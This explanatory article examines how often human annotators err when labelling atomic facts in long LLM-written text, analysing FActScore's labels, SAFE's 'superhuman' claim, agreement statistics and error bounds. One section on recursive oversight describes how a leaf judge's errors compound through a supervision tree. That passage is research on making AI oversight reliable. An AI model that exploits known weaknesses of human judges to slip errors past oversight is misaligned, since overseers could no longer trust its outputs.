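# How often people err when checking atomic facts in long AI-written text

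## What is an atomic fact, and how is a long text checked one fact at a time?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often give answers several paragraphs long that mix correct statements with errors. To measure how much of a long answer is correct, researchers split it into atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and check each one against a source such as Wikipedia or web search results. At first people did the checking. Researchers then judged automatic checkers against these human labels, so mistakes in the labels affect any conclusion about the checkers. The human error rate also matters for AI safety, because some proposals for supervising advanced AI systems end with a person judging one short claim.

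Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) gave the method its present form in *FACTSCORE*. They asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT, and PerplexityAI, which adds a search engine to a language model, for biographies of 183 people. A ChatGPT biography contained about 35 atomic facts, or 4.4 per sentence, and 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Labeling such a sentence either "supported" or "unsupported" is wrong for part of it. Earlier researchers had tried a third label for partial support, but that label is subjective and can lower agreement between annotators. Others counted a text as supported only if every piece of it was. Under that rule, a biography with two thirds of its facts right scores zero, the same as one with a tenth right.

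### From paragraph to labels

The first step is to split the text into facts. Min and colleagues had a program cut each biography into sentences and pass them to InstructGPT, which listed the facts in each. Human annotators then corrected the lists, splitting facts further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%, so the model more often split too finely than too coarsely. Splitting too finely distorts a score because overlapping facts cause the same information to be counted several times. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) give the example of a statement about a museum, Longwood House, that was split into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best of these, and that it is one of the best in the world.

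Other statements are hard to split. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a population figure for France that holds for 2026 and excludes the overseas departments. Without the year and the exclusion, it is unclear what an annotator should check, but if everything stays in one claim, a wrong year makes the whole claim false even when the rest is right. *TriQua* therefore attaches the year and the exclusion to the core claim as separate qualifiers and scores each one.

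Next, each claim has to make sense by itself. Nobody can check "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" without knowing which film. Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in 2024 and tested it against FActScore's human labels. It has a language model rewrite each claim to make such references specific. Song and colleagues instead show the model the neighbouring sentences while it extracts the claims. Making claims self-contained seems to help. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) reports worse results when this step was left out or the model had to do it implicitly.

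FActScore's annotators, by contrast, saw the original sentence and had instructions to interpret each fact in light of it. The instructions give the example of a sentence saying that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry while she was at the Sorbonne. The fact "Marie Curie was in Sorbonne University" then counts as supported only if she was there when she won. The annotator is therefore judging a fuller claim than the atomic fact states, and a later checker who sees only the atomic fact is answering a slightly different question.

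The next step is to check whether each fact is relevant. FActScore's annotators could mark a fact irrelevant if its whole sentence had nothing to do with the request, or if it elaborated on an earlier fact found to be unsupported. SAFE uses a language model to judge relevance. The relevance check is probably the least necessary step. Song and colleagues found that SAFE's filter threw out claims worth checking, and Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) dropped the relevance check from their own checker in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*.

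The annotator then looks for evidence and assigns a label. FActScore's annotators were freelance fact-checkers who could follow links and search anywhere in English Wikipedia. They marked a fact "supported" if they found text that backed it and "not supported" otherwise. Two annotators labeled each fact in a tenth of the data, and they agreed on 88% to 96% of those labels. The "not supported" label covers both facts that the evidence contradicts and facts for which there is no evidence either way, and the latter seem to be far more common. When Song and colleagues had three annotators compare 320 claims with Google results, 55% were supported and under 3% were contradicted. The other 42% were inconclusive, nearly always because some part of the claim had no evidence either way. So "not supported" usually means that the annotator searched and found no evidence, and the annotator has to decide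 when to stop looking.

### The score

Write y for a response, A for the list of its atomic facts and C for the source. The factual precision of the response is

f(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ 1[C supports a], summed over every fact a in A,

where |A| is the number of facts and the bracketed term equals 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 if it does not. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. Refusals drop out, which flatters a cautious model: ChatGPT declined about 14% of the requests.

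Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula:

1. Whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate.
2. Every fact carries the same weight.
3. The pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap.

They chose biographies and Wikipedia because the pair meets these conditions reasonably well, though not fully. For example, Wikipedia gives conflicting start dates for Tim Fischer's term as Australian ambassador to the Holy See, 2009 in the text and 2008 in a table. The assumption about debate matters most for human error. If careful annotators can defensibly disagree about a claim, the claim is ambiguous and neither annotator has made an error. A label error is a label that is wrong under the rules the annotator was following. A raw count of disagreements includes both ambiguous claims and label errors.

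The formula also does not count omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that scores well even though it never explains how she returned to the line of succession.

One sentence from their data shows the scoring at work. It comes from a biography of the performer Ylona Garcia and names three television programmes as examples of her appearances. The annotated version contains eight facts:

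| Atomic fact (lightly reworded) | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been in various TV shows | Supported |
| Garcia has been in *ASAP* | Supported |
| *ASAP* is short for All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party | Supported |
| *ASAP* is a TV show | Supported |
| Garcia has been in *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* | Not supported |
| Garcia has been in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not supported |
| *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* is a TV show | Irrelevant |
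| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show | Irrelevant |

Four of the eight facts are supported, which gives 4/8, or 50%. Dropping the irrelevant facts first would give 4/6, or 67%. The published totals fit only the first method. For InstructGPT, supported facts make up 42.3% of the total, and the model answered 99.5% of prompts. Dividing 42.3% by 99.5% gives the reported score of 42.5%, with irrelevant facts still in the denominator. Excluding irrelevant facts would raise PerplexityAI's score from 71.5% to about 85%.

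The last two rows also show that labels can depend on one another. *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is presumably a TV show, and the annotator marked that fact irrelevant only because they had rejected the claim that Garcia appeared in it. If they had wrongly accepted that claim, the second label would probably have changed too.

### Supported is not the same as true

FActScore instructed annotators to use only Wikipedia and ignore their own knowledge, so "not supported" is the correct label for a true statement that Wikipedia omits. To see how often this happens, Min and colleagues took 30 unsupported facts from ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people and searched the wider web. Three had support elsewhere, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which appears in Google Books. This 10% rate can't be assumed to hold for biographies in general, because the sample is small and Wikipedia probably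 has the least information on obscure people.

An annotator who misses evidence can also mark a false claim as supported in good faith. For example, one Wikipedia passage credited the film *Kick* with bringing Sajid Nadiadwala several awards for a directing debut, but a table listed only one award. An annotator who found only the passage could have made this mistake.

The same checker can look much more or less accurate depending on the source used. Zhao and colleagues had three people judge 786 facts from biographies using the whole internet, and took the majority verdict as the reference label. FActScore's automatic rater matched that verdict on 70% of facts and SAFE on 84%. Zhao and colleagues attribute FActScore's lower figure mainly to its narrow source. For example, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty says that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's page supports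 this, but Flaherty's page does not. A rater limited to Flaherty's page correctly answers "not supported", but is marked wrong because the reference label is based on the whole web.

### Two kinds of automatic rater

Checking one biography by hand cost Min and colleagues about $4, so they also built an automatic rater, a program that uses a language model to label claims in place of a person. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025), which rebuilt the program with openly available models, describes the steps. The program searches a stored copy of Wikipedia, using the topic and the atomic fact as its query, and takes the five most relevant passages. It places them above the fact, adds the question "True or False?", and reads the model's answer. The original program searched only the page about the biography's subject, a narrower source than the human annotators had.

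Retrieval is the weak point. Min and colleagues examined 30 mistakes by a version of the checker that used ChatGPT as the judge. In 70% of them, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence, and in another 17%, an irrelevant passage misled the model. Showing that an actor never appeared in a film, for example, requires reading the whole page rather than five excerpts.

The other kind of rater runs a new web search for every claim. SAFE has a language model write Google queries one at a time, reading the results of each before writing the next. By default, it makes five queries per fact, then reasons about the results and assigns a label. Zhao and colleagues found that this took about 28 minutes and cost about 50 cents per response when the steps ran one after another. VeriScore, a simpler rater built by Song and colleagues, uses the claim itself as the query and reads up to ten results.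 A newer design in *DeepFact* (2026) reads the entire report for context, then plans several queries, some to find relevant documents and others to pull details out of them.

Web search solves the coverage problem, but Google's results change over time, as *PASS-FC* (2025) points out. The same claim can therefore get a different label a year later.

### Agreement and accuracy

Two measures describe how well a person or program labels claims. The agreement rate is the share of claims to which two labellers give the same label. Accuracy is the share for which one labeller's answer matches the reference label, which the study treats as correct.

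Some agreement happens by luck. Chance-corrected measures allow for this, and the best known is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through an example of two obstetricians reading 20 fetal heart traces, and the same numbers can be used for claims. Suppose annotator A marks 6 of 20 claims as not supported, and annotator C marks the same 6 and 3 more. They agree on 17 claims, or 85%. If each had labelled at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 52%. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), about 0.69. Krippendorff's alpha, which pools all the labels to estimate chance agreement and can handle missing labels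 and more than two annotators, is also 0.69 here.

Suppose a careful audit then supplies reference labels, which show that A was right about the three disputed claims and that both annotators accepted four claims the source does not support. A's accuracy is 16 out of 20, or 80%. C's is 13 out of 20, or 65%, with four false acceptances (unsupported claims marked as supported) and three false rejections (supported claims marked as unsupported). The agreement rate is still 85% and kappa is still 0.69, because both compare the annotators only with each other, so neither figure reveals the four shared mistakes. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) notes that agreement alone does not prove labels valid, though a lack of it can expose unclear guidelines.

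Kappa and alpha can also understate agreement. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that both can be low when one label dominates, even if the judges usually match. If two annotators both accept 90 of 100 claims and each rejects a different five of the remaining ten, they agree 90% of the time, but their kappa is slightly below zero.

The phrase "error rate" can also mislead. Min and colleagues report an error rate below 2% for their automatic rater, but they mean the gap between its overall score and the human one. Ten false acceptances and ten false rejections would cancel out, giving an error rate of zero. On ChatGPT's biographies, one version of the rater came within 0.4 percentage points of the human score, but its F1 for identifying unsupported facts was only 70.5 out of 100. F1 combines the share of its flags that were right with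 the share of unsupported facts it caught.

### Recursive oversight and the leaf judge

The same kind of splitting appears in plans for supervising AI systems. A person may be unable to tell directly whether a long technical argument is sound. In recursive oversight, an overseer splits that question into smaller ones and keeps splitting until someone can judge each piece directly. The questions form a tree, and the person who judges the small claims at the ends of its branches is called the leaf judge.

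*Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how to supervise AI on questions that people struggle to judge, split a model's answers into facts and ran a modified SAFE on each. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet then used the results to give the final verdict. Software did the leaf judge's job here. If a person does that job instead, every verdict higher in the tree depends on that person's labels.

The effect of an error depends on how the scheme combines the verdicts on the leaves. In an average such as factual precision, false acceptances and false rejections partly offset each other. Errors matter much more in an argument that needs every step to hold. Suppose it has 35 steps, about as many as a ChatGPT biography has facts. If the leaf judge is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 17% chance of getting all 35 right. A second opinion would catch many independent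 errors, but it would not have caught the four claims that A and C both accepted.

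## How good were the human labels behind FActScore?

Each label in about nine tenths of FActScore's data comes from one person. Min and colleagues had a second person label the rest as well, and they re-examined a few dozen labels themselves. These checks give a rough idea of how often the annotators erred and why, but not a precise error rate.

### The annotators and their task

Min and colleagues hired freelancers through Upwork, a website where clients choose individual workers, and paid them $15 to $25 an hour. For the labeling step, they recruited people who listed fact-checking as their expertise. Each had to pass a two-hour qualification test and got individual feedback during it. Because the expertise was self-declared, the test is better evidence of their skill.

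A different group had already corrected InstructGPT's lists of facts. The fact-checkers then worked through batches of three biographies of the same person, one from each model. A full batch contained about 100 facts and took about 25 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds per fact. Those 25 minutes included reading the biographies, rewriting any sentence with an error, and clicking on a Wikipedia sentence backing each supported fact. Many facts are quick to check, and annotators could label all the facts in a sentence with one click. Still, an average of 15 seconds leaves little time to search several Wikipedia pages for a fact missing from the first one.

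Annotators were told to give evidence only for facts they labeled as supported. An auditor can check those labels quickly by reading the chosen sentence, but often has to repeat the search to check a rejected fact.

The instructions also set more than one standard, so two annotators who followed them carefully could reach different answers. "Supported" meant that Wikipedia showed the fact to be definitely correct, but a subjective statement only had to be reasonable in context. For example, an annotator could accept that someone's breakthrough was the film *Parasite* if it was one of their important works, unless others were clearly more important. "Liz Taylor and Richard Burton divorced" is literally true, but it counted as not supported unless a later sentence in the biography mentioned that they remarried.

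### How often two annotators agreed

In the 10% of batches labeled twice, the two freelancers agreed on 96% of labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT, and 88% for PerplexityAI. Each figure is based on at most about 18 biographies (10% of 183 people), and all three together are based on roughly 1,700 facts.

Correcting for chance makes the differences in agreement larger. If the facts labeled twice had the same mix of supported, not supported and irrelevant labels as the full dataset, kappa was about 0.93 for InstructGPT, 0.82 for ChatGPT, and 0.73 for PerplexityAI. PerplexityAI's figure falls the most partly because 72% of its facts were labeled supported, which makes annotators more likely to agree by chance. But its 12% disagreement rate is substantial even before the correction.

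The lower agreement on PerplexityAI probably comes from its use of search, which left its annotators with more judgments that people disagree on. A model without search often invents things about obscure people, and an invented award or film is fairly easy to reject. PerplexityAI copies from web pages, and Min and colleagues describe its errors as much more subtle. It sometimes repeated a journalist's praise as fact, or mixed in material about someone with a similar name. It also copied text unrelated to the request. Annotators marked a sentence irrelevant for this reason in about 25% of its biographies, compared with about 1% for the other two models.

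### Why they disagreed

Min and colleagues sorted disagreements by cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different interpretations of the fact | 21% | Gerhard Fischer is an inventor |
| Subjective claim | 21% | Chadwick Boseman became an African American pioneer |
| Mistake by an annotator | 21% | Jack Leach is a left-handed batsman |
| Likely from the text but not stated | 16% | Leach has "since" joined England's Test cricket team |
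| How strictly to judge | 11% | A building was the first in Edmonton with LEED certification, a green-building rating |
| Wikipedia contradicts itself | 5% | The year Tim Fischer became ambassador to the Holy See |
| Two people with similar names | 5% | Carlos Alfonso and Carlos J. Alfonso |

Both annotators can be right when they disagree, as in the case of Gerhard Fischer. The title of his Wikipedia page calls him an inventor, and he patented a metal detector in 1931. But Alexander Graham Bell had invented one about fifty years earlier, and Fischer mainly turned the device into a product, so whether he is an inventor depends on what the word requires. In the LEED case, Wikipedia says the building was the first in Edmonton to reach LEED Gold. A lenient annotator would accept that as support, while a strict one would point out that another building could have earned a lower rating earlier.

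The Leach example is a label error. Wikipedia does list him as a left-handed batter, but in a table of current players on the England team's page. One annotator evidently missed it.

Min and colleagues attribute about 70% of the disagreements to claims that are inherently debatable. Annotators disagreed on about 9% of facts overall, so debatable claims would account for disagreement on roughly 6% of facts, and mistakes for disagreement on about 2%. Only one of the two labels is wrong when a mistake causes the disagreement, so about 1% of all labels would be mistakes.

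These estimates are rough because they may rest on only 19 cases. The percentages in the table exactly match counts of four, four, four, three, two, one and one out of 19. If so, "subjective" leads "how strictly to judge" by only two cases. The examples all come from PerplexityAI biographies, and five of the nine that Min and colleagues print are about Boseman or Leach. The broad conclusion that most disagreements came from debatable claims is safer than the ranking of causes, but it too may apply mainly to PerplexityAI.

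The 1% figure is also probably too low, because it includes only mistakes that one annotator made and the other avoided. If both had checked only Leach's own page for his batting style, they would have agreed on the wrong label.

### The error of looking on only one page

The annotation tool opened on the page Min and colleagues expected to be most useful, normally the one about the biography's subject, but they instructed annotators to check other pages too. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), in its own human evaluation of FActScore, also counts a fact as supported if any Wikipedia page verifies it. Rejecting a fact after reading only the subject's page is therefore a label error, even if that page doesn't mention the fact.

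Min and colleagues examined 30 randomly chosen PerplexityAI facts labeled "not supported" and found that three of the labels (10%) were wrong, typically because the information was on another Wikipedia page. For example, PerplexityAI wrote that Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of *Românul*. Arbore's own page doesn't mention this, but the *Românul* page confirms it.

In 13 of the other 27 cases, a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted the claim, so those labels are fairly secure. For example, PerplexityAI wrote that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in 2023, but Wikipedia gave the year as 2020. In another seven, Min and colleagues upheld the rejection because Wikipedia left out something it should have mentioned if the claim were true. If all three errors were missed evidence, annotators were wrong in three of the ten cases where they had rejected a fact after finding nothing.

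Even the re-check may have missed evidence. Min and colleagues cite both Julia Faye's page and the page for the 1934 film *Cleopatra* to confirm that she was not in it, but they cite only Kang Ji-hwan's page for a claim that the actor gave money to charities.

The count of three errors also depends on how strictly one applies the rules. One of the 30 facts was a remark that little information exists about Arbore's life. Min and colleagues describe it as irrelevant to the subject, so it arguably should have been labeled "irrelevant". A strict auditor might therefore count four errors. Five more facts were subjective, and the instructions give some room to accept such claims, so an auditor more willing to accept them might dispute several more labels.

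In the other random check, three of 30 unsupported ChatGPT facts had support outside Wikipedia. This doesn't count against the annotators, who had followed the rules. But it could affect much of the dataset, because the check drew on people in the lowest two of five popularity levels, and Min and colleagues sampled all five evenly.

Min and colleagues examined 30 apparent mistakes by their automatic rater and blamed the human label in only one case. But the sample would have missed most errors that annotators made by reading only the subject's page, because the rater also used only that page and would usually have given the same label.

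### What 30 labels can establish

If three of 30 randomly chosen "not supported" labels are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 2% to 27%. That sample is too small to tell whether the annotators rarely erred or got more than a quarter of these labels wrong. Min and colleagues would have needed to check nearly 400 labels to measure a 10% error rate to within three percentage points.

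The effect on PerplexityAI's overall score is smaller, because only 12% of its facts were labeled "not supported". If a tenth of those labels were wrong, about 1.2% of all its labels would be wrong, and its score would rise from 71.5% to about 72.7%. The 1.2% is close to the 1% estimate from the disagreements, but each estimate depends on three or four cases, so the match could be luck. The estimated 10% error rate in "not supported" labels matters more for testing whether an automatic rater can find unsupported facts. For example, a rater that found the *Românul* page and correctly accepted the claim about Arbore would be marked wrong.

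The 10% error rate may not apply to ChatGPT and InstructGPT. PerplexityAI's text comes partly from real web pages, so its rejected facts are more likely than ChatGPT's inventions to appear somewhere in Wikipedia. But annotators rejected 32% of ChatGPT's facts and 43% of InstructGPT's, so a lower error rate could still produce as many wrong labels.

Both random checks also left out facts labeled "supported". *Re-Ex* (2024), which used the ChatGPT labels to test a method of correcting errors, counts 3,194 supported facts and 1,692 unsupported ones across 157 biographies. A check of only the rejected facts would therefore skip nearly two thirds of these labels and miss any facts wrongly accepted.

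### What single labeling leaves unknown

For about 165 of the 183 people, only one freelancer labeled each biography. If the estimates above hold, several percent of those facts are ambiguous and another 1% or more have wrong labels, but the data doesn't show which ones. The dataset records only one answer about whether someone like Gerhard Fischer is an inventor, so if an automatic rater gives the other defensible answer, it counts as an error.

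The errors may also be clustered. One person labeled all three biographies in a batch, so a freelancer who rarely looked beyond the subject's page could have affected about 100 labels at a time. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) notes that statistical methods often treat each label as independent even though most annotators label many items. It recommends that dataset makers consider having more people label each item.

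*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese dataset in which three professional annotators judged every claim using the same set of up to ten web pages and recorded the passage they relied on. If one annotator found evidence and the other two found none, the label followed the evidence. This rule helps when two annotators miss a relevant page, because a majority vote would keep their error. But it also means that one annotator who misreads a passage can override two who were right to find nothing.

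Niwa and colleagues also dated each label, so that later checkers know when it was meant to be correct. FActScore's labels have no dates, and Wikipedia has changed since 2023. The Japanese labels cost about $7.50 per claim, while FActScore's cost $4 per biography, or 10 to 15 cents per fact. At $7.50 each, the ChatGPT labels that *Re-Ex* counted would have cost about $37,000 instead of about $630.

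Even for the more expensive procedure, the agreement check didn't test how often annotators would miss the relevant passage when searching for it themselves. Two further annotators relabeled 50 of the Japanese claims, and their labels and the originals all matched in 94% of cases. But they received the passage that the original annotators had used, so the 94% shows only that people read the same passage consistently.

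Researchers still use FActScore's labels to rank automatic raters. In 2025, Lage and Ostermann compared the scores of four openly available models with the human scores on the three sets of biographies and added up each model's gaps. Gemma had the smallest total, 12.2 percentage points, followed by Llama 3.1 with 13.4. If the annotators had accepted slightly too many facts, making each human score one point too high, the order would reverse, with Llama 3.1 at 12.4 and Gemma at 13.2.

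## Did the SAFE study show that human annotators were often wrong?

Wei and colleagues ran SAFE on facts that people had already labeled for FActScore, then re-checked a sample of the facts that SAFE and the person had labeled differently. They sided with SAFE in most cases. This is good evidence that many of the disputed human labels were wrong by the re-checkers' standard, but it doesn't show how often people err under FActScore's own rules, because the annotators had to rely on Wikipedia while the re-checkers could search the whole web.

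The study became known for a bolder claim, that AI agents "can achieve superhuman rating performance". VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* quotes this line from Wei and colleagues and reports that some experts questioned what "superhuman" meant. The article also gives percentages for the comparison, but a press article is weak support for an error rate, so the worked example below uses invented numbers.

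### From disputed labels to an error rate

Re-checking disputes gives a minimum error rate for each side. Let D be the share of facts on which a person and an automatic rater disagree, h the share of those disputes in which the person is wrong, and r the share in which the rater is wrong. Let s be the share of all facts on which both give the same wrong label. Then:

human error rate = D × h + s

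rater error rate = D × r + s

Suppose a person and an automated rater disagree on 20% of facts, and a re-check of 100 of those disagreements shows that the person was wrong in 75 and the rater in 25. The person then erred on at least 15% of all facts (20% × 75%), and the rater on at least 5%.

These figures are minimums because the re-check covered only facts on which the annotators and SAFE disagreed. For example, an inaccurate Wikipedia sentence that credits the film *Kick* with several directing awards could mislead both an annotator and SAFE. Both would then accept the claim, and the error would not be re-checked.

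Shared errors add the same amount to both error rates, so the gap between person and rater stays at ten percentage points, but the ratio shrinks. If both also gave the same wrong label on another 10% of facts, the person would err on 25% and the rater on 15%, so the person would make about 1.7 times as many errors as the rater instead of three times as many. Re-checking disputes is therefore a sound way to find out which of two labellers is better, but a poor way to measure how accurate either one is.

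The sample of 100 disputes also introduces sampling error. With 75 human errors in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for h, the share of disputes in which the human was wrong, runs from about 65% to 83%. This puts the minimum human error rate between 13% and 17%. The uncertainty is larger for FActScore, because a few careless annotators could account for many of the disputes.

Researchers could estimate the shared errors by also re-checking a random sample of the agreed facts. If they checked 100 and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the agreed labels were wrong.

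### Can annotators agree on 91% of facts and still err often?

Min and colleagues put the overall agreement between FActScore's paired annotators at 91%. At first sight, that rules out an error rate anywhere near 15%. Suppose there are two possible labels, and each annotator errs on a share e of facts, independently of the other. They agree when both are right, which has probability (1 − e)², or when both are wrong, which has probability e². The agreement rate is therefore

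A = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e).

If two annotators err independently and at the same rate, 91% agreement implies that each is wrong on about 4.7% of facts. If each were wrong on 15%, they would agree on only 74.5%. FActScore had three labels, so two annotators could both be wrong and still disagree, but the implied error rate is still about 4.7% if annotators who err pick between the two wrong labels at random.

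The assumption that errors are independent matters much more. Without it, all that follows from the agreement rate is a minimum. If there are two labels and one of them is right, every disagreement contains exactly one error. The average error rate is then half the disagreement rate plus the share of facts that both annotators get wrong. FActScore's 9% disagreement rate accounts for an error rate of 4.5%, and any further errors must be shared:

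| Error rate of each annotator | Agreement if errors are independent | Facts both must get wrong if agreement is 91% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 82% | 5.5% |
| 15% | 74.5% | 10.5% |
| 20% | 68% | 15.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% | 20.5% |

For example, suppose all annotators mislabel the 10% of facts whose evidence is on pages none of them opens, and each errs independently on 5% of the rest. Each annotator would be wrong on 14.5% of all facts, yet any two would agree on 91%.

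FActScore's annotators did miss evidence in this way, but probably not on that scale. The annotators rejected a little over a quarter of the facts in the dataset. If a tenth of those rejections were wrong, as in Min and colleagues' re-check of 30 of PerplexityAI's rejected facts, the errors would affect less than 3% of all facts. For missed evidence to cause shared errors on 10% of facts, more than a third of rejections would have to be wrong, which is outside even the wide margin of error on a sample that small. Shared errors in accepting facts could make up the difference, but Min and colleagues did not re-check a sample of accepted facts.

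The 4.5% minimum also assumes that every fact has one correct label. If most disagreements come from debatable claims, as Min and colleagues found, annotators can disagree on 9% of facts while making clear mistakes on far fewer than 4.5%. So the agreement rate alone doesn't set a minimum or a maximum for label errors.

Agreement also depends heavily on who does the labeling. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students labeled 200 claims from FActScore's dataset and agreed on only 73%. If they made mistakes independently and equally often, each mislabeled about 16% of the claims. With only 200 claims, their error rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 12% to 21%.

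The same 200 claims provide an argument for automatic raters that doesn't require re-checking the claims. The language model gpt-5-nano agreed with one student on 76.5% of claims and with the other on 77%, which is more often than the students agreed with each other. If all three made errors independently, these figures imply that each student erred on about 16% of claims and the model on about 11%. But the argument is fragile because the differences in agreement amount to only seven or eight claims out of 200, and the researchers conclude only that the model performs on par with an individual person.

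### When a wider search turns correct labels into errors

A re-checker who can use the whole web will count some of the annotators' correct rejections as errors, because the standard has changed.

Two small checks suggest how often this happens. In one, Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 rejected ChatGPT facts about little-known people and found support for three. Annotators rejected 32% of ChatGPT's facts, so if a tenth of those rejections changed, about 3% of all its labels would change. For InstructGPT, which had more rejections, the figure would be about 4%.

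Song and colleagues took 15 claims that their annotators had found inconclusive after reading short extracts from search results. They then read the full web pages and, where necessary, searched again. They found evidence for only one claim, that the software framework Google Angular supports a technique called dependency injection. The extracts didn't mention that Google maintains Angular, but a notice at the end of the page did. Two other claims were too vague to check, and a popular science article weakly contradicted another. More searching changes some labels, but in both checks most of the unsupported claims remained unsupported.

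*FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) gives some reason to think that the choice of source matters little. The paper's experiment replaced SAFE's Google search with a search of 33 million Wikipedia passages. The resulting counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported facts and 0.82 for unsupported ones. Huang and Chen concluded that the change had very little effect.

But correlated counts don't show that individual facts got the same labels. If the Wikipedia version had rejected three more facts than SAFE in every response, the correlation would still have been 1. The lower correlation for unsupported facts also fits the idea that the source matters most when a rater fails to find evidence. And Huang and Chen's program searched all of Wikipedia, so the experiment doesn't show how annotators who checked only one or two pages would have done.

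Annotators had missed supporting evidence on Wikipedia in three of 30 sampled rejections, and three of 30 had support elsewhere on the web. If both rates held across FActScore, a re-check using the web would overturn about a fifth of all rejections, or 5% to 6% of all labels. About half of those would be real label errors, and the rest would change only because the re-check accepted evidence from outside Wikipedia. A human error rate well above 6% would need another explanation, such as debatable claims, annotators accepting false claims, or samples of 30 that happened to contain too few errors.

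The direction of a dispute helps to separate these explanations. If the person rejected a fact and SAFE accepted it, both may have been right under their own rules, because a wider search can easily find support that Wikipedia lacks. The wider search usually can't explain a dispute in which the person accepted a fact and SAFE rejected it, because the web includes Wikipedia, although other sources can sometimes show that Wikipedia is wrong. If a re-check supports SAFE's rating in such a case, the person probably made a mistake in accepting the fact.

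Re-checkers could determine whether the annotators were often wrong by judging each disputed fact twice, once against Wikipedia as it stood when the annotator worked and once against the whole web. Only the Wikipedia verdicts would show how many of the annotators' labels were errors.

### Disputes over relevance and wording

Some disagreements between SAFE and the human annotators have little to do with evidence. FActScore's annotators marked about 14% of facts irrelevant, and SAFE rates relevance independently. An annotator and SAFE can therefore label a fact differently even if they would agree on whether the web supports it.

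Song and colleagues ran SAFE's extraction steps on five texts and examined the claims that its relevance check removed. The check removed 11% of the 211 claims, and 58% of those were relevant, so it wrongly removed roughly 6% of all claims. In one case, an answer to a request for examples of especially beautiful castles described Castello Maniace in Siracusa, and SAFE removed a claim about when the castle was built. The other 42% of removals were reasonable, because the removed statements were tautologies or not claims at all.

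Because there are three possible labels, SAFE and the human annotator can also both be wrong about the same fact. Suppose the person marks a fact irrelevant and SAFE marks it not supported, but the correct label is supported. Counting only the disputes SAFE got right would miss this human error. In the invented example, suppose the automated rater was right in 75 disputes, the person in 20, and neither in five. The person was then wrong in 80 of the 100 disputes, which raises the minimum human error rate from 15% to 16%.

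Debatable claims, however, inflate the estimate, because a re-checker who has to choose a winner will count one of two defensible labels as an error. Disputes between people and SAFE probably include fewer debatable claims than disputes between two people, because a program makes some mistakes that people rarely make. But if 30 of the 75 disputes that went against the person were debatable, only 45 would be clear label errors, and the minimum human error rate would fall from 15% to 9%.

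The choice of re-checkers matters most for these claims. Wei and colleagues did the re-checking themselves. Even if they were honest, they could have favored SAFE, because they had decided what it should count as support and would tend to read borderline claims the same way. Independent re-checkers who didn't know which label came from SAFE would be more convincing, especially if they could answer that both labels were defensible.

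### Better than which people?

The strongest argument that SAFE is "better than human" is that it does more work on each fact and treats the last fact in a batch the same as the first. The responses that Zhao and colleagues had people label averaged 44 facts. SAFE took almost 29 minutes per response, or roughly 40 seconds per fact, compared with about 15 seconds for FActScore's annotators, and it still cost far less.

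*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a similar advantage on a different task. When judging pairs of long factual answers, AI agents with fact-checking tools matched the reference labels more often than human annotators did. The researchers suggest that time limits and fatigue may affect people but not the agents. They also cite earlier work showing that an assertive tone can skew how many factual errors people think a response contains. If so, annotators will tend to make the same mistakes on confidently written text, and a second annotator will often not catch the first one's mistakes. A program that looks up every claim could catch these shared errors.

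Critics can reply that the human labels were a weak standard to beat. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) makes this argument about SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests on which AI systems have outscored people. One test involves telling apart the senses of a word, but the people who set the human score were not lexicographers and had no list of senses to consult. FActScore's annotators were better prepared, but most of their facts have only one person's label, whereas some of SuperGLUE's human scores came from a majority vote of five workers. Beating FActScore's labels shows that SAFE is better than one person working quickly, which is far from enough to call it "superhuman".

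Zhao and colleagues collected their labels under better conditions. Their three annotators were university students, not professional fact-checkers. They had 40 minutes of training and practiced on 50 examples, which the researchers reviewed with them to clarify the criteria. They could search the whole web, and labeling the 786 facts took about ten hours. If each student spent ten hours, that is about 46 seconds per fact, three times as long as FActScore's annotators spent.

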